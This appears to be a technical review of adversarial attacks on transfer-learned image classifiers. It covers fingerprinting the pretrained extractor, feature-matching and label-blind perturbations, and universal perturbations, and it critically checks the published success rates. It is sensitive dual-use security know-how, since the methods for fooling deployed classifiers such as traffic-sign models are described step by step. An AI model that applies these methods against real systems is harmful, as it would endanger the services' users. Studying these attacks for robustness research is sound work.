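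The test fails after fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the extractor from f to f′. An image with f(x) = 0 will generally have f′(x) ≠ 0, and W maps these nonzero features to unequal logits. On the retrained traffic-sign and flower classifiers, G never fell below 0.839. A high G for every candidate can therefore mean either that the right model is not on the list or that the builder retrained it. Wang and colleagues expect feature matching to work less well in both cases, so an attacker could use the test to find classifiers that are easier to attack.

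### Classifiers built from official tutorials

Wang and colleagues next built classifiers with frozen extractors by following the tutorials for Google Cloud ML, PyTorch and Microsoft's CNTK library. They identified the pretrained model each time from the fingerprint pictures, and feature matching then produced the intended wrong label in most attempts.

| Platform | Pretrained model | Task | G for the right model | DSSIM budget | Targeted success |
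|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | 5 flowers | 0.061 | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft CNTK | VGG16 | 102 flowers | 0.0045 | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants and bees | 0.004 | 0.001 | 88.0% |

The three success rates are not directly comparable. The CNTK attack had three times the budget of the others, and where the only classes were ants and bees, any misclassification gave the attacker's intended label.

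Not all three settings were defaults. Google's tutorial froze the extractor, and its sample code had no option to unfreeze it. PyTorch's tutorial covered both freezing and full fine-tuning but indicated that freezing gave higher accuracy. CNTK's default was ResNet18 with full fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues changed both, so the 99.4% does not apply to someone who followed that tutorial as written. Full fine-tuning does not always prevent the attack, though, since a fully fine-tuned version of the PyTorch classifier was almost as vulnerable as the frozen one.

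For ethical reasons, Wang and colleagues attacked only classifiers they had built themselves and not those of real customers, although Google advertised some of these customers by name. They informed researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publishing.

These tutorials date from 2018, so the results cannot show how exposed a builder who follows current ones would be. Software still steers users towards particular models. Hugging Face's software, for example, loads Google's vit-base-patch16-224 if the user does not name a model, according to its *Image Classification* guide. But that default is for running a finished classifier, so it is weak evidence of how people train new ones.

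### When the service returns only a label

The zero-feature test requires the Softmax outputs, but many services return only the predicted class. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test for this case that uses pairs of images.

For each candidate extractor, the attacker takes several ordinary photographs. For each photograph x, the attacker searches for a second picture x′ with nearly the same features, starting from a plain grey image. The search has no perturbation budget because x′ does not have to look like anything, and the result often resembles noise. If the classifier uses that extractor, it should give x and x′ the same label. The attacker sends every pair to the classifier and chooses the candidate with the largest share of matching labels. If that share is below 30%, or below 1.5/C for a classifier with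 C classes where C is less than five, the attacker concludes that the right model is not among the candidates.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 126 classifiers with frozen extractors, one for every combination of seven pretrained models, six tasks and three heads. The method takes two queries per pair for each candidate model.

| Pairs per candidate | Queries for seven candidates | Correct identifications |
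|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.68% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.13% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.24% |
| 20 | 280 | 97.62% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% |

Some black-box attacks need a similar number of queries to alter a single picture. Here the attacker makes the queries once per classifier, and can reuse the same pairs against other classifiers. The images should be photographs, but they don't have to resemble the victim's training data. With random noise instead, accuracy reached only 65.08% at 100 pairs, because the classifiers often gave all the noise the same label.

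Labels can also match by accident, especially when there are few classes. Pairs made for VGG19 matched on 66% to 86% of attempts against dog-or-cat classifiers that used VGG16, compared with 4% to 13% against classifiers with 100 classes. The full test also wrongly identified a candidate for 5 of 18 classifiers whose pretrained model was not among the candidates, and for 5 of 36 classifiers trained from scratch.

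Chen and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version. The attacker sets aside all matches on the most common label and accepts the result only if at least seven other matches remain. They chose seven for a 1% significance level, because it is the smallest whole number n for which 2⁻ⁿ is below 0.01. With ten pairs per candidate, 32 of the 126 results passed, and all 32 were correct. With 50 pairs, 125 passed, and all were correct.

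The pairs can still work after some fine-tuning, unlike the zero-feature test, because the two pictures' features need only stay close enough to get the same label. Identification accuracy generally fell as the builder retrained more layers. The evidence weakened most for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, which contain batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the features using averages from the training data, and Chen and colleagues suspect that updating the averages on new pictures shifts the features considerably.

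Builders can also deliberately make identification harder. Randomly cropping each picture to 85% of its area and resizing it reduced correct identifications from 21 of 21 to 13, but also lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%. Wang and colleagues had proposed another defence, retraining the extractor to move its features away from the published ones. This reduced correct identifications to 7 of 21, where guessing would give about 3. Chen and colleagues tried to get around both defences by matching shallower layers, but this identified even fewer models. They did not test an attacker who matches several layers at once.

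### When the candidate's weights are secret too

Some companies sell access to an extractor without publishing its weights. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, show that an attacker can still work out which extractor a classifier uses. The attacker can send pictures to each candidate extractor and receive feature vectors, but cannot compute gradients directly. The attacker therefore changes a picture slightly in random directions and estimates the gradient from how the features change.

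For each candidate, the attacker takes ten photographs and makes five pictures that match the features of each photograph. In the experiments, making these pictures took a million queries to the candidate, which would cost an estimated total of about $100 at commercial prices. The attacker sends the victim far fewer queries, about 310 to test six candidates. As in Chen and colleagues' method, the attacker counts how often a crafted picture gets the same label as the photograph it imitates. The attacker accepts a candidate if its count stands out from the rest by more than 1.7 standard deviations.

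This method identified the extractor in 16 of 18 classifiers, all with frozen extractors, and gave no answer for the other two. Some of these identifications rest on little evidence. In a classifier of 101 kinds of food, the attack identified CLIP from one match among 50 pictures. The other five candidates had no matches, and when only one of six candidates has any matches, its count is always 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, whether it is 1 or 50. When the right model was missing from the candidates, the method named a wrong one in one of six tests.

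Knowing the extractor makes it much easier to copy the rest of the classifier. Fu and colleagues sent 50,000 photographs of everyday objects to a CIFAR-10 classifier, recorded only the labels it returned, and trained a new head on the labeled photographs. With the right extractor, the copy gave the same label as the original on 92.8% of test pictures, compared with 69.1% for a copy that used CLIP. For a classifier of house numbers, the copy with the right extractor matched on only 28.5%, so photographs of everyday objects are not enough to copy every head.

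## How much accuracy is lost when the attacker does not know the classes?

An attacker who has identified the extractor may still know nothing about the task. The classifier could sort flowers, faces or X-rays, and the service may not publish its classes. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer must then choose a direction to shift the features without knowing where the class boundaries are.

In the most damaging tests on frozen extractors, an attacker who does not know the classes lowers accuracy almost as much as one who does. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025), an attack using only the extractor cut one classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%, while an attack that also used the head cut it to zero. Accuracy fell less in other experiments, and random noise alone can cause a good part of those smaller losses.

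### Distances in place of logits

PGD normally follows the gradient of a loss computed from the logits, which come from the head. Abdelkader and colleagues tested whether distances between feature vectors could replace them. For each class y, the attacker averages the feature vectors of labelled pictures of that class. This average is the class centroid, μ_y, and the substitute logit is the picture's distance from it:

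d_y(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_y‖

These logits are upside down, because a large value means that the picture is far from the class. The attacker therefore lowers the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, whereas ordinary PGD raises it. Suppose there are two classes, and a picture's features lie at distance 1 from the correct centroid and 3 from the other. Softmax gives the correct class 12%, for a loss of 2.13. If the attack moves the features so that the distances become 2.5 and 1.5, the share rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31, while the picture now lies closer to the wrong class. (The printed formula asks for a maximum, but the paper's text describes a minimisation, which is the version that works.)

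Abdelkader and colleagues generated the adversarial images on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 and tested them on other networks. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack at ε = 8/255.

| Network under attack | Centroid attack | PGD using the first network's head |
|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet18 | 10.57% | 11.01% |
| MobileNetV2 | 26.35% | 29.91% |
| SENet18 | 23.74% | 22.39% |

For the second ResNet18, the two attacks also differed by at most 2.4 percentage points at three smaller budgets. The feature vectors evidently carry enough information to replace the head.

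However, this attacker knew the classes, since computing the centroids requires labelled pictures of each one. The attacker did not have the victim's extractor, because the second ResNet18 had been trained from a different random start. A grey-box attacker has the exact extractor but usually no labelled pictures.

### Borrowing the pretrained model's classes

For an attacker who does not know the classes, Abdelkader and colleagues propose a "label-blind" attack. A model pretrained on ImageNet usually comes with a head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the attacker can use as stand-ins for the unknown ones. The attacker runs the image through the complete pretrained model, ranks the 1,000 logits, and picks the class at a chosen rank. The attacker then uses PGD to lower the loss for that class within the perturbation budget.

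The attack can use a picture that belongs to no ImageNet class. If the pretrained model ranks one animal first and another second for a photograph of a frog, the attack can push the photograph's features towards the second animal. The attacker hopes this will also move them across a boundary in the new head.

To test this, Abdelkader and colleagues froze an ImageNet extractor and trained a new head on CIFAR-10 images, which they enlarged to fit. The classifier mislabelled 22.10% of the test images when they were unaltered and 66.19% after 80 steps of the attack at ε = 8/255.

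However, random noise of the same magnitude alone raised the error to 44.38%, so the classifier was already fragile. Noise could account for about 22 points of the 44-point increase, and the attacker's knowledge of the extractor added only the other 22. The paper's abstract reports a loss of accuracy of "over 40%" without this comparison. The attack did raise the error more than noise at every number of steps tested, so its effect is real.

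The paper also names two different extractors for this test. It first describes the victim as a ResNet50, but then describes an attack on "the same pre-trained ResNet18 feature extractor", and the abstract also describes the victim as a ResNet18. The word "same" suggests that one of the names is a slip and that attacker and victim shared an extractor as intended. If they did not, the experiment measured how well the attack transfers between networks, and a shared extractor might have allowed more damage.

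The attack caused more errors when the stand-in class ranked high in the pretrained model's predictions than when it ranked lower. Abdelkader and colleagues infer that the features easiest to disturb on the old task are also the easiest to disturb on the new one, although the two tasks have different training data.

### Pushing the features away from the original

Many self-supervised encoders have no classes for the attacker to use. The "backbone attack" of Arakelyan and colleagues works on these too, because it uses only feature vectors. It is the undirected push described earlier, which uses PGD to increase 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′)).

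The cosine depends on the direction of the feature vectors, not their length. The vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine of 1, so moving from one to the other gains the attacker nothing, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6. This suits a single-layer head whose constants are close to zero, because doubling the feature vector then doubles every logit and leaves the predicted class unchanged. An attack that only stretched the vector would therefore waste its budget.

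Pulfer and colleagues use nearly the same loss but first subtract the average feature vector of a set of training pictures. Some extractors produce features that are not centred on zero, and cosines between such features mean little without this correction. Their main tests used DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer that outputs one vector for each patch of a picture and one, the class token, for the whole picture. They froze two sizes of the model and trained heads for classification and segmentation (outlining the objects in a picture).

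All the attacks changed the images by the same amount, a root-mean-square difference of about 2.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The table shows the classification accuracy after the attacks.

| What the attack was aimed at | Small DINOv2 | Larger DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| Class token only | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Patch vectors only | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Class token and patch vectors | 2.0% | 2.1% |
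| The classification head | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The segmentation head | 40.6% | 43.9% |

Blurring, JPEG compression and doubled brightness each lowered the smaller model's classification accuracy by less than two percentage points, so general fragility is a much less likely explanation here than in Abdelkader and colleagues' test. In the last row, an attack designed for segmentation left over 40% of the answers correct, which shows that using the wrong head can be worse for the attacker than using none.

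The best layer to attack may depend on how the extractor was trained. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, reduced the cosine similarity at each layer of three vision transformers in turn. The similarity fell furthest at layers 1 to 3 of one model, 7 to 9 of another, and 11 and 12 of the third. The lower it fell, the more often the altered pictures fooled classifiers built on that model. An attacker can therefore compare layers and choose the most promising one without querying the victim.

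Their finished attack automates this choice. It starts by attacking the first layer and stops there if the similarity falls below a threshold. Otherwise it attacks the middle and deep layers together, finds the layers where the similarity fell most, and starts again on only those layers. With a budget of 10/255, the average success rate was above 90% across ten datasets, three pretraining methods and three ways of adapting the models.

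### Comparing attackers with different knowledge

Arakelyan and colleagues also measured how much each piece of missing information weakens an attack. They built 352 classifiers from 21 published backbones, most of them convolutional, across four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet breeds and flowers. Each classifier's backbone was either frozen or fully fine-tuned, with one or three new layers on top.

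Each classifier was the victim in turn. The other classifiers built on the same backbone served as proxies, meaning models an attacker might train independently after guessing how the victim was made. The attacker runs PGD on the whole proxy, including its head, and sends the resulting images to the victim. There were about 20,000 pairs of proxy and victim.

A wrong guess about whether the builder had fine-tuned the backbone weakened the attack most. A wrong guess about the dataset, and so about the classes, had the second-largest effect, and the number of layers in the head mattered least. The backbone attack, which requires no guesses, was more effective than almost all the proxy attacks and nearly as effective as a white-box attack.

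This seems to conflict with the results of Musso and colleagues, whose substitute head raised the success rate against CLIP from 50% to 100%. But they trained that head on the same dataset as the detectors they attacked. A substitute head can help an attacker who knows the task well, but if the attacker guesses the task poorly, using one may work less well than ignoring the head.

On average, the backbone attack also changed the victim's Softmax outputs more than the white-box attack did. Arakelyan and colleagues measured this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A large shift does not necessarily mean a high success rate, because each picture counts as at most one error however far its probabilities move.

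The success rates include pictures that the victim would have mislabelled anyway. Average transfer rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 47.71% for a backbone trained to recognise rotated pictures to 89.86% for one trained to add colour to grey pictures. Random guessing among ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time, so the 89.86% may partly reflect a classifier that was poor before the attack.

Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack far outperformed a "strong black-box attack", the Square attack, which makes random changes to a picture and uses the victim's answers to decide which to keep. But they allowed the Square attack only ten queries per picture, and they say black-box attacks usually need at least 1,000. The comparison shows that the backbone attack is better for someone who can send only a handful of queries, but not that it beats a black-box attack given the usual number,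 so the white-box comparison is more informative.

Arakelyan and colleagues also compared knowing the backbone's weights with knowing everything except the weights. They trained two sets of classifiers with the same datasets and methods but different batch sizes (the number of pictures processed between weight updates), then attacked one set using the other as proxies. The backbone attack did at least as well on average as this proxy attack, and they conclude that having the backbone's weights is equivalent to knowing all the other details.

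The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because both sets started from the same published backbone, a ResNet-50 trained with the self-supervised method SwAV. The proxies therefore lacked only the victim's final weights. The experiment shows that knowing the builder's recipe adds little once the attacker has the backbone. It did not test an attacker who knows the recipe but has a different backbone.

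### Why attacks on the old classes can fail

When Wang and colleagues attacked the pretrained model on its own classes, fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures also fooled their new classifiers. Abdelkader and colleagues' attack also started from the old classes, but it raised the error rate 22 percentage points more than noise did.

The new head's different boundaries cannot be the whole explanation, because the label-blind attack was tested on a new head too. The two attacks also differ in how far past a boundary they push an image. Wang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change that works and so ends just past the nearest boundary. PGD keeps lowering its loss after crossing the boundary and may use the whole perturbation budget.

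A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose a picture has the features (3, 1), and the old head outputs class A rather than class B when the first feature is larger than the second. The shortest shift to a tie is (−1, 1), which leads to (2, 2). Now suppose the new head has two other classes, C and D, and outputs C when the first feature is positive. At (2, 2) it still outputs C. A shift three times as long in the same direction leads to (0, 4), where C and D tie. Any longer shift changes the output to D, even though the direction is not ideal for the new head.

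Studies of transfer between separately trained models support this explanation. *TREND* (2020) reports that images made with PGD fooled other networks more readily than those made with Carlini and Wagner's method or DeepFool, another attack that looks for the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner's method has a setting, κ, that controls how far the wrong class must lead before the search stops. Raising κ improved transfer but made the perturbation larger. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) likewise says it is widely accepted that attacks aiming for a confident wrong answer transfer better than those aiming for the smallest change.

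Pulfer and colleagues' segmentation result is closer to Wang and colleagues' situation, because the frozen extractor was shared and only the head differed. The attack on the segmentation head used a perturbation of the same size as the other attacks. Targeting the wrong head made the attack much weaker, but it still cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 40.6%. A difference between heads alone is therefore unlikely to explain a success rate below 0.3%, at least if vision transformers and convolutional networks are alike in this respect.

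The attack most likely had little effect because the perturbations were very small and pointed in a direction that mattered little to the new head. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues mention only the head and don't report repeating the test with larger perturbations. Their traffic-sign and flower classifiers may also have resisted the attack because the builders had retrained some or all of the extractor, but the face and iris classifiers, whose extractors were fully frozen, withstood it just as well.

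Feature matching fooled the same face classifier in most attempts, so this failure does not mean that a frozen extractor is safe. It shows only that an attack designed to barely cross the old boundaries is a poor test of the new classifier.

### When attacker and victim have different extractors

If the attacker has the wrong extractor, an image that shifts its features a lot may shift the victim's only slightly. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on 18 vision transformers, crafting adversarial images on one and trying them on classifiers and segmentation models built on another. The attacks generally transferred poorly, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes trained by the same method, but even then it often failed.

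*Two Sides of the Same Coin* compares related and unrelated networks more directly. The experiments used single-step FGSM attacks on digits and small photographs. In one arrangement, the victim had been fine-tuned from the attacker's network, or both had been fine-tuned from a common ancestor. In the other, both networks had been trained from scratch. The measure was

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

where a_w is the victim's accuracy under a white-box attack and a_b its accuracy when the attacker uses the other network. A γ of zero means that the attacker loses nothing by working without the victim. Related networks gave lower values than unrelated ones, so a shared origin helped the attacker. But the attacker and victim had the same classes in these tests, which makes the task easier than the label-blind one.

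Attacks can still transfer when the networks, training pictures and classes all differ. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues divided part of ImageNet into two non-overlapping groups of 15 classes. They trained the attacker's networks on one group and the victim networks on the other.

The attacker first sends the victim model ordinary pictures from the attacker's own classes and records the labels it returns. If the victim usually labels small vehicles as "large vehicle", then "small vehicle" can serve as a proxy for that class. The attacker then alters a picture so that the attacker's own networks process it like a picture of the proxy class. One version of the attack does this at the output layer. The other trains small auxiliary models to recognise the proxy class from the features at several inner layers, and changes the picture until those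 models assign it to that class.

The table shows four of the class pairs. The first number is the share of pictures that got any wrong label, and the number after the slash is the share that got the label the attacker intended. The last row comes from a larger test, in which the attacker's networks classified pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the victim networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place.

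| Proxy class | Intended class | Output-layer attack | Inner-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 26.3% / 6.2% | 75.8% / 65.3% |
| Train | Large vehicle | 29.5% / 8.1% | 60.8% / 44.8% |
| Boat | Large vehicle | 25.2% / 1.1% | 59.9% / 2.1% |
| Mountain tent | Campsite | 56.0% / 2.0% | 88.9% / 59.5% |

The victims labelled every picture correctly before the attack, so existing mistakes do not inflate these figures. But the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one, and the attacker crafted each picture on two or three networks at once. These two differences may explain why the results look better than those of Pulfer and colleagues. The attacker also had to query the victim to find the proxies, although many pairs were obvious enough to guess.

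Attacks could fail even with a good proxy. The victim models often labelled boats as large vehicles, yet they gave that large-vehicle label to only 2.1% of pictures altered to resemble boats. Success also depended on the starting picture. When the attacker tried to make the victim models output "snake", 84% of attempts succeeded with pictures of monkeys and 32% with pictures of clothing.

An earlier study, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), tested when using the attacker's own head helps. The attack worked on five inner layers of a ResNet-50, with or without an extra term for the network's output. The extra term raised targeted success from 38.6% to 57.9% when a DenseNet-121 victim had the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, but lowered it from 45.5% to 36.3% when the victim sorted pictures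 into only 15 broader classes. The researchers suggest that the two networks' boundaries were then too different for the attacker's head to help.

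## Can one perturbation work on every image and every task?

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture, so the attacker needs the picture first. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker can add to any picture. If it is also downstream-agnostic, meaning that the attacker made it without knowing the victim's task, the same δ should fool both a flower classifier and a traffic-sign classifier that share an extractor. An attacker could compute it as soon as someone publishes the extractor, before anyone has built those classifiers.

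Finding one perturbation that works on every picture is harder than altering one picture, because the attacker cannot push each picture in its own best direction. If the extractor were linear, δ would shift every picture's features by the same amount. In the earlier two-class example, a picture with the features (3, 1) belongs to class A and one with (1, 3) to class B. A shift of (−3, 0) moves the first to (0, 1), which changes its label to B, and the second to (−2, 3), which is still B. A large common shift sends every picture to one class, which changes 90% of the answers if there are ten equally common classes. Real extractors are not linear, so pictures can move in different directions, but the success rates of some of the strongest universal attacks are still close to this limit.

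The classic method, UAP, goes through a set of images one by one, finds the smallest extra change that moves each image across a class boundary, and adds that change to δ. It therefore depends on the pretrained model's class boundaries, which a new head replaces.

### Raising the activity of the first layer

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, ignore class boundaries and look for the δ that produces the largest outputs in the network's first layer:

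maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f₁(x) is the set of numbers the first layer outputs. The perturbation raises these numbers across the whole image and drowns out the useful ones, such as the responses to a car's tyres and lamps.

They chose the first layer after comparing networks before and after fine-tuning, because the early layers had changed least. An attack on those layers should therefore survive retraining better than an attack on later ones. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) had already focused on the first layer, but because separately trained networks resemble one another most there.

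The strongest version of the attack also adds δ to images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, which keeps δ from becoming too specialised. The attacker needs the extractor and a set of photographs. Ban and Dong used ImageNet, which was also the pretraining data. They let δ change each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale.

They fine-tuned each extractor on ten datasets, including cars, pets, food, birds and house numbers. The table shows the average accuracy over the ten. The brightness shift adds 0.05 to every pixel value. The fourth column shows whichever earlier universal attack did the most damage.

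| Extractor | No attack | Brightness shift | Best earlier attack | Ban and Dong's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | 86.4% | 86.2% | 30.7% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-101 (SimCLR) | 87.3% | 87.0% | 40.7% | 27.8% |
| Vision transformer (MAE) | 87.7% | 87.5% | 22.3% | 4.7% |

The brightness shift shows that the size of the change alone does not explain the damage. It is a mild test, though, since a uniform shift leaves every edge and texture in place. Random noise of the same strength would have been a better comparison.

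The perturbation also had little effect on some tasks, which is not visible in the averages. With ResNet-101, it cut accuracy on pets from 90.6% to 5.0%, but accuracy on house numbers fell only from 97.4% to 88.6%. Ban and Dong also tested each perturbation at four points in the search and reported the best result. An attacker who cannot test the victim would have to guess when to stop, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the attack would work.

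To explain why their method works on new tasks, Ban and Dong measured the average cosine similarity between the gradients for different pictures. On ResNet-101 it was 0.61 for a basic version of their attack and 0.002 for UAP. UAP fooled the pretrained model on 88.1% of ImageNet pictures and the fine-tuned classifiers on 43.9% of theirs, while the basic version's rates were 37.4% and 67.0%. Ban and Dong conclude that high similarity between gradients makes a perturbation effective after fine-tuning.

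Ban and Dong's measurements only partly support this. An improved version of UAP had even lower agreement, 0.0008, yet it was the best of the earlier attacks on the ResNet-101 classifiers. On the transformer, the basic version had a cosine of 0.14 and an average success rate of 94.0%, while a competing attack with a cosine of 0.13 reached only 53.4%. A simpler explanation seems to be that the attack targets a layer that fine-tuning barely changes. Giving the later layers of ResNet-50 a dominant weight in the objective lowered the average success rate from 72.6% to 62.4%.

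### Training a generator against the encoder

Zhou and colleagues' attack, AdvEncoder, works on the feature vector and does not require the pretraining data. It trains a generator that, unlike Lei and colleagues' generator, always receives the same random input and so always outputs the same δ. Optimising δ directly with the same loss worked less well.

The generator's loss has three terms:

L = L_adv + 5 · L_hfc + L_q

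The first term compares the altered picture's features with those of the original and of other pictures:

L_adv = ln [ exp(s(x′ᵢ, xᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x′ᵢ, xⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine between two feature vectors, the sum runs over other unaltered pictures, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Lowering this term makes the altered picture's features less similar to those of its original and more similar to those of other pictures.

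The second term rewards changes to fine detail, because Zhou and colleagues expect networks to depend heavily on texture. It is −‖H(x′) − H(x)‖, where H is a filter that keeps only the high-frequency part of a picture, such as edges and grain. If the perturbation is added to the picture, so that x′ = x + δ, and H is linear, as standard high-pass filters are, then H(x′) − H(x) equals H(δ). The term then doesn't depend on the picture and just favours a fine-grained δ. The third term, ‖x′ − x‖, keeps the change small.

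Zhou and colleagues made two kinds of attack this way, a faint perturbation with a budget of 10/255 and a patch in the bottom right corner that replaces 3% of the picture. The patch's pixels can take any value. In their 64 by 64 pixel pictures, the patch is a square about 11 pixels wide.

The attacks targeted classifiers built on 14 ResNet-18 encoders, and in the main tests only the head was trained. The attacker's training images came from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The table shows the results for the SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet.

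| Task | Clean accuracy | Perturbation, trained on CIFAR-10 | Perturbation, trained on ImageNet | Patch, trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 90.3% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 62.5% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 89.4% |
| 43 traffic signs | 93.7% | 64.3% | 83.7% | 94.3% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 48.8% | 71.5% | 79.7% | 99.0% |

The last three columns are success rates, and the remaining accuracy cannot be calculated from them. Zhou and colleagues define the attacker's aim as changing the classifier's answer, so a change from one wrong label to another may count as a success. The rate is evidently not the share of wrong answers, because one competing attack scored 6.8% on the STL-10 classifier, which mislabelled 37.5% of unaltered pictures. Clean accuracy on the ImageNet classes was below 50%, so many of the successes there may have changed answers that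 were already wrong, without lowering accuracy.

The attack succeeded more often on all four tasks when the attacker used ImageNet images rather than CIFAR-10 images, but this encoder was also pretrained on ImageNet. The attack is supposed to work without knowledge of the pretraining data, which this attacker had.

The patch was more effective on every task, and it probably made the classifier assign nearly all pictures to a single class. Its success rates were about 90% with ten classes and 99% with 100, as would be expected if every picture were assigned to the same class. A second patch, trained on ImageNet pictures, had the same success rates to two decimal places on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and the ImageNet classes.

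A visible square with unrestricted colours is a much larger change than ten steps per pixel, so the patch results are weak evidence about faint perturbations. However, visibility doesn't fully explain the new patch's success. On STL-10, an older kind of patch with the same set-up succeeded in 34.6% to 79.0% of cases across six encoders, compared with 82.4% to 90.7% for the new one.

Zhou and colleagues also ran Ban and Dong's strongest attack on these six STL-10 classifiers. It succeeded in 30.6% to 53.6% of cases, compared with 53.0% to 61.7% for AdvEncoder's perturbation. The test did not favour an attack on early layers, which has an advantage when the builder retrains the rest of the network.

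### Driving up selected neurons

Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, attack classifiers of aerial photographs. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Manipulation, picks a neuron φ in the extractor and searches for a δ that raises its output to a target value t on every picture:

minimise the average of (t − φ(x + δ))² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

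Rezaei and Liu had earlier increased the activation of single neurons without limiting the change to the image. Bai and colleagues set the target activation, t, ten standard deviations above the neuron's mean on ImageNet. In a trial with one ResNet-50 neuron, this reduced the victim model's accuracy to 5.3%. Much higher targets worked less well, and a target of 5,000 reduced accuracy only to 18.4%.

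A second version raises 12 neurons at once. It starts from one neuron and keeps adding the neuron that shares the most information with the set Ω chosen so far:

I(Ω; φ) = ½ ln [ det Σ_Ω · det Σ_φ / det Σ_Ω∪φ ]

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the neurons in a group vary together over many pictures. For two neurons with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is zero for uncorrelated neurons and 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9. The method therefore selects neurons that tend to rise and fall together, which may make them easier to raise with a single perturbation.

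This formula for mutual information measures only linear relationships, because it assumes normally distributed outputs and uses only covariances. Bai and colleagues say that mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships that a correlation would miss, which is true in general but not of this formula.

The attacker needs no aerial photographs to compute the perturbations. Bai and colleagues computed them from 5,000 ImageNet images and tested them on two aerial-scene datasets, UCM with 21 classes and AID with 30. The builders of the target classifiers had frozen the convolutional layers and retrained only the last layer of each ResNet or the last three layers of each VGG network. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten perturbations per attack.

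| Dataset and network | No attack | One neuron | Random group | Correlated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, ResNet18 | 93.2% | 18.3% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| UCM, ResNet50 | 94.5% | 20.9% | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| UCM, VGG11 | 90.8% | 50.2% | 32.3% | 28.3% |
| UCM, VGG19 | 91.3% | 28.4% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| AID, ResNet18 | 89.7% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| AID, ResNet50 | 90.4% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| AID, VGG11 | 89.8% | 35.9% | 19.2% | 16.1% |
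| AID, VGG19 | 87.4% | 24.4% | 11.2% | 8.9% |

Attacking the correlated group of neurons lowered the classifiers' accuracy by an average of 74.7 percentage points on UCM and 80.0 on AID. (The paper prints 75.96 for UCM because of a subtraction error for VGG19.) Most of the improvement over attacking a single neuron came from attacking several at once. Choosing them by mutual information rather than at random increased the drop by only 1.9 points on UCM and 2.5 on AID.

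The paper's introduction gives lower figures, average drops of 48 percentage points on UCM and 60 on AID. These come from a different test, in which the attacker computed the perturbation on one network and used it against a classifier built on another, such as MobileNet or EfficientNet. Individual drops ranged from 21.0 to 59.9 points on UCM and from 33.0 to 70.9 on AID.

That test suggests that much of the damage does not depend on sharing an extractor. The budget of 16/255 was also large, and Bai and colleagues compared their attack only with unaltered pictures and other versions of their own method, not with random noise of the same strength or any earlier universal attack. The results show that these classifiers fail under the perturbations, but not how much the attacker gained from knowing the extractor.

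### Steering pictures to a chosen label

The three attacks above aim for any change of label. Forcing a particular label seems to require knowing which labels the task uses, and the attacker does not know them. The generator of Lei and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem by copying the features of a threat image.

Although the attack is called "targeted", the attacker has limited control over the resulting label. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered pictures the same label as the threat image, whatever that label is. With a photograph of a sheep as the threat image, the attack on one CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded every time, even though CIFAR-10 has no sheep class. An attacker who wants a specific label, such as "speed limit", has to know enough about the task to supply a suitable picture.

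The table shows the average targeted success rate over the ten encoders in their main tests.

| Generator trained on | CIFAR-10 classifiers | STL-10 classifiers | Animal classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animal photographs | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

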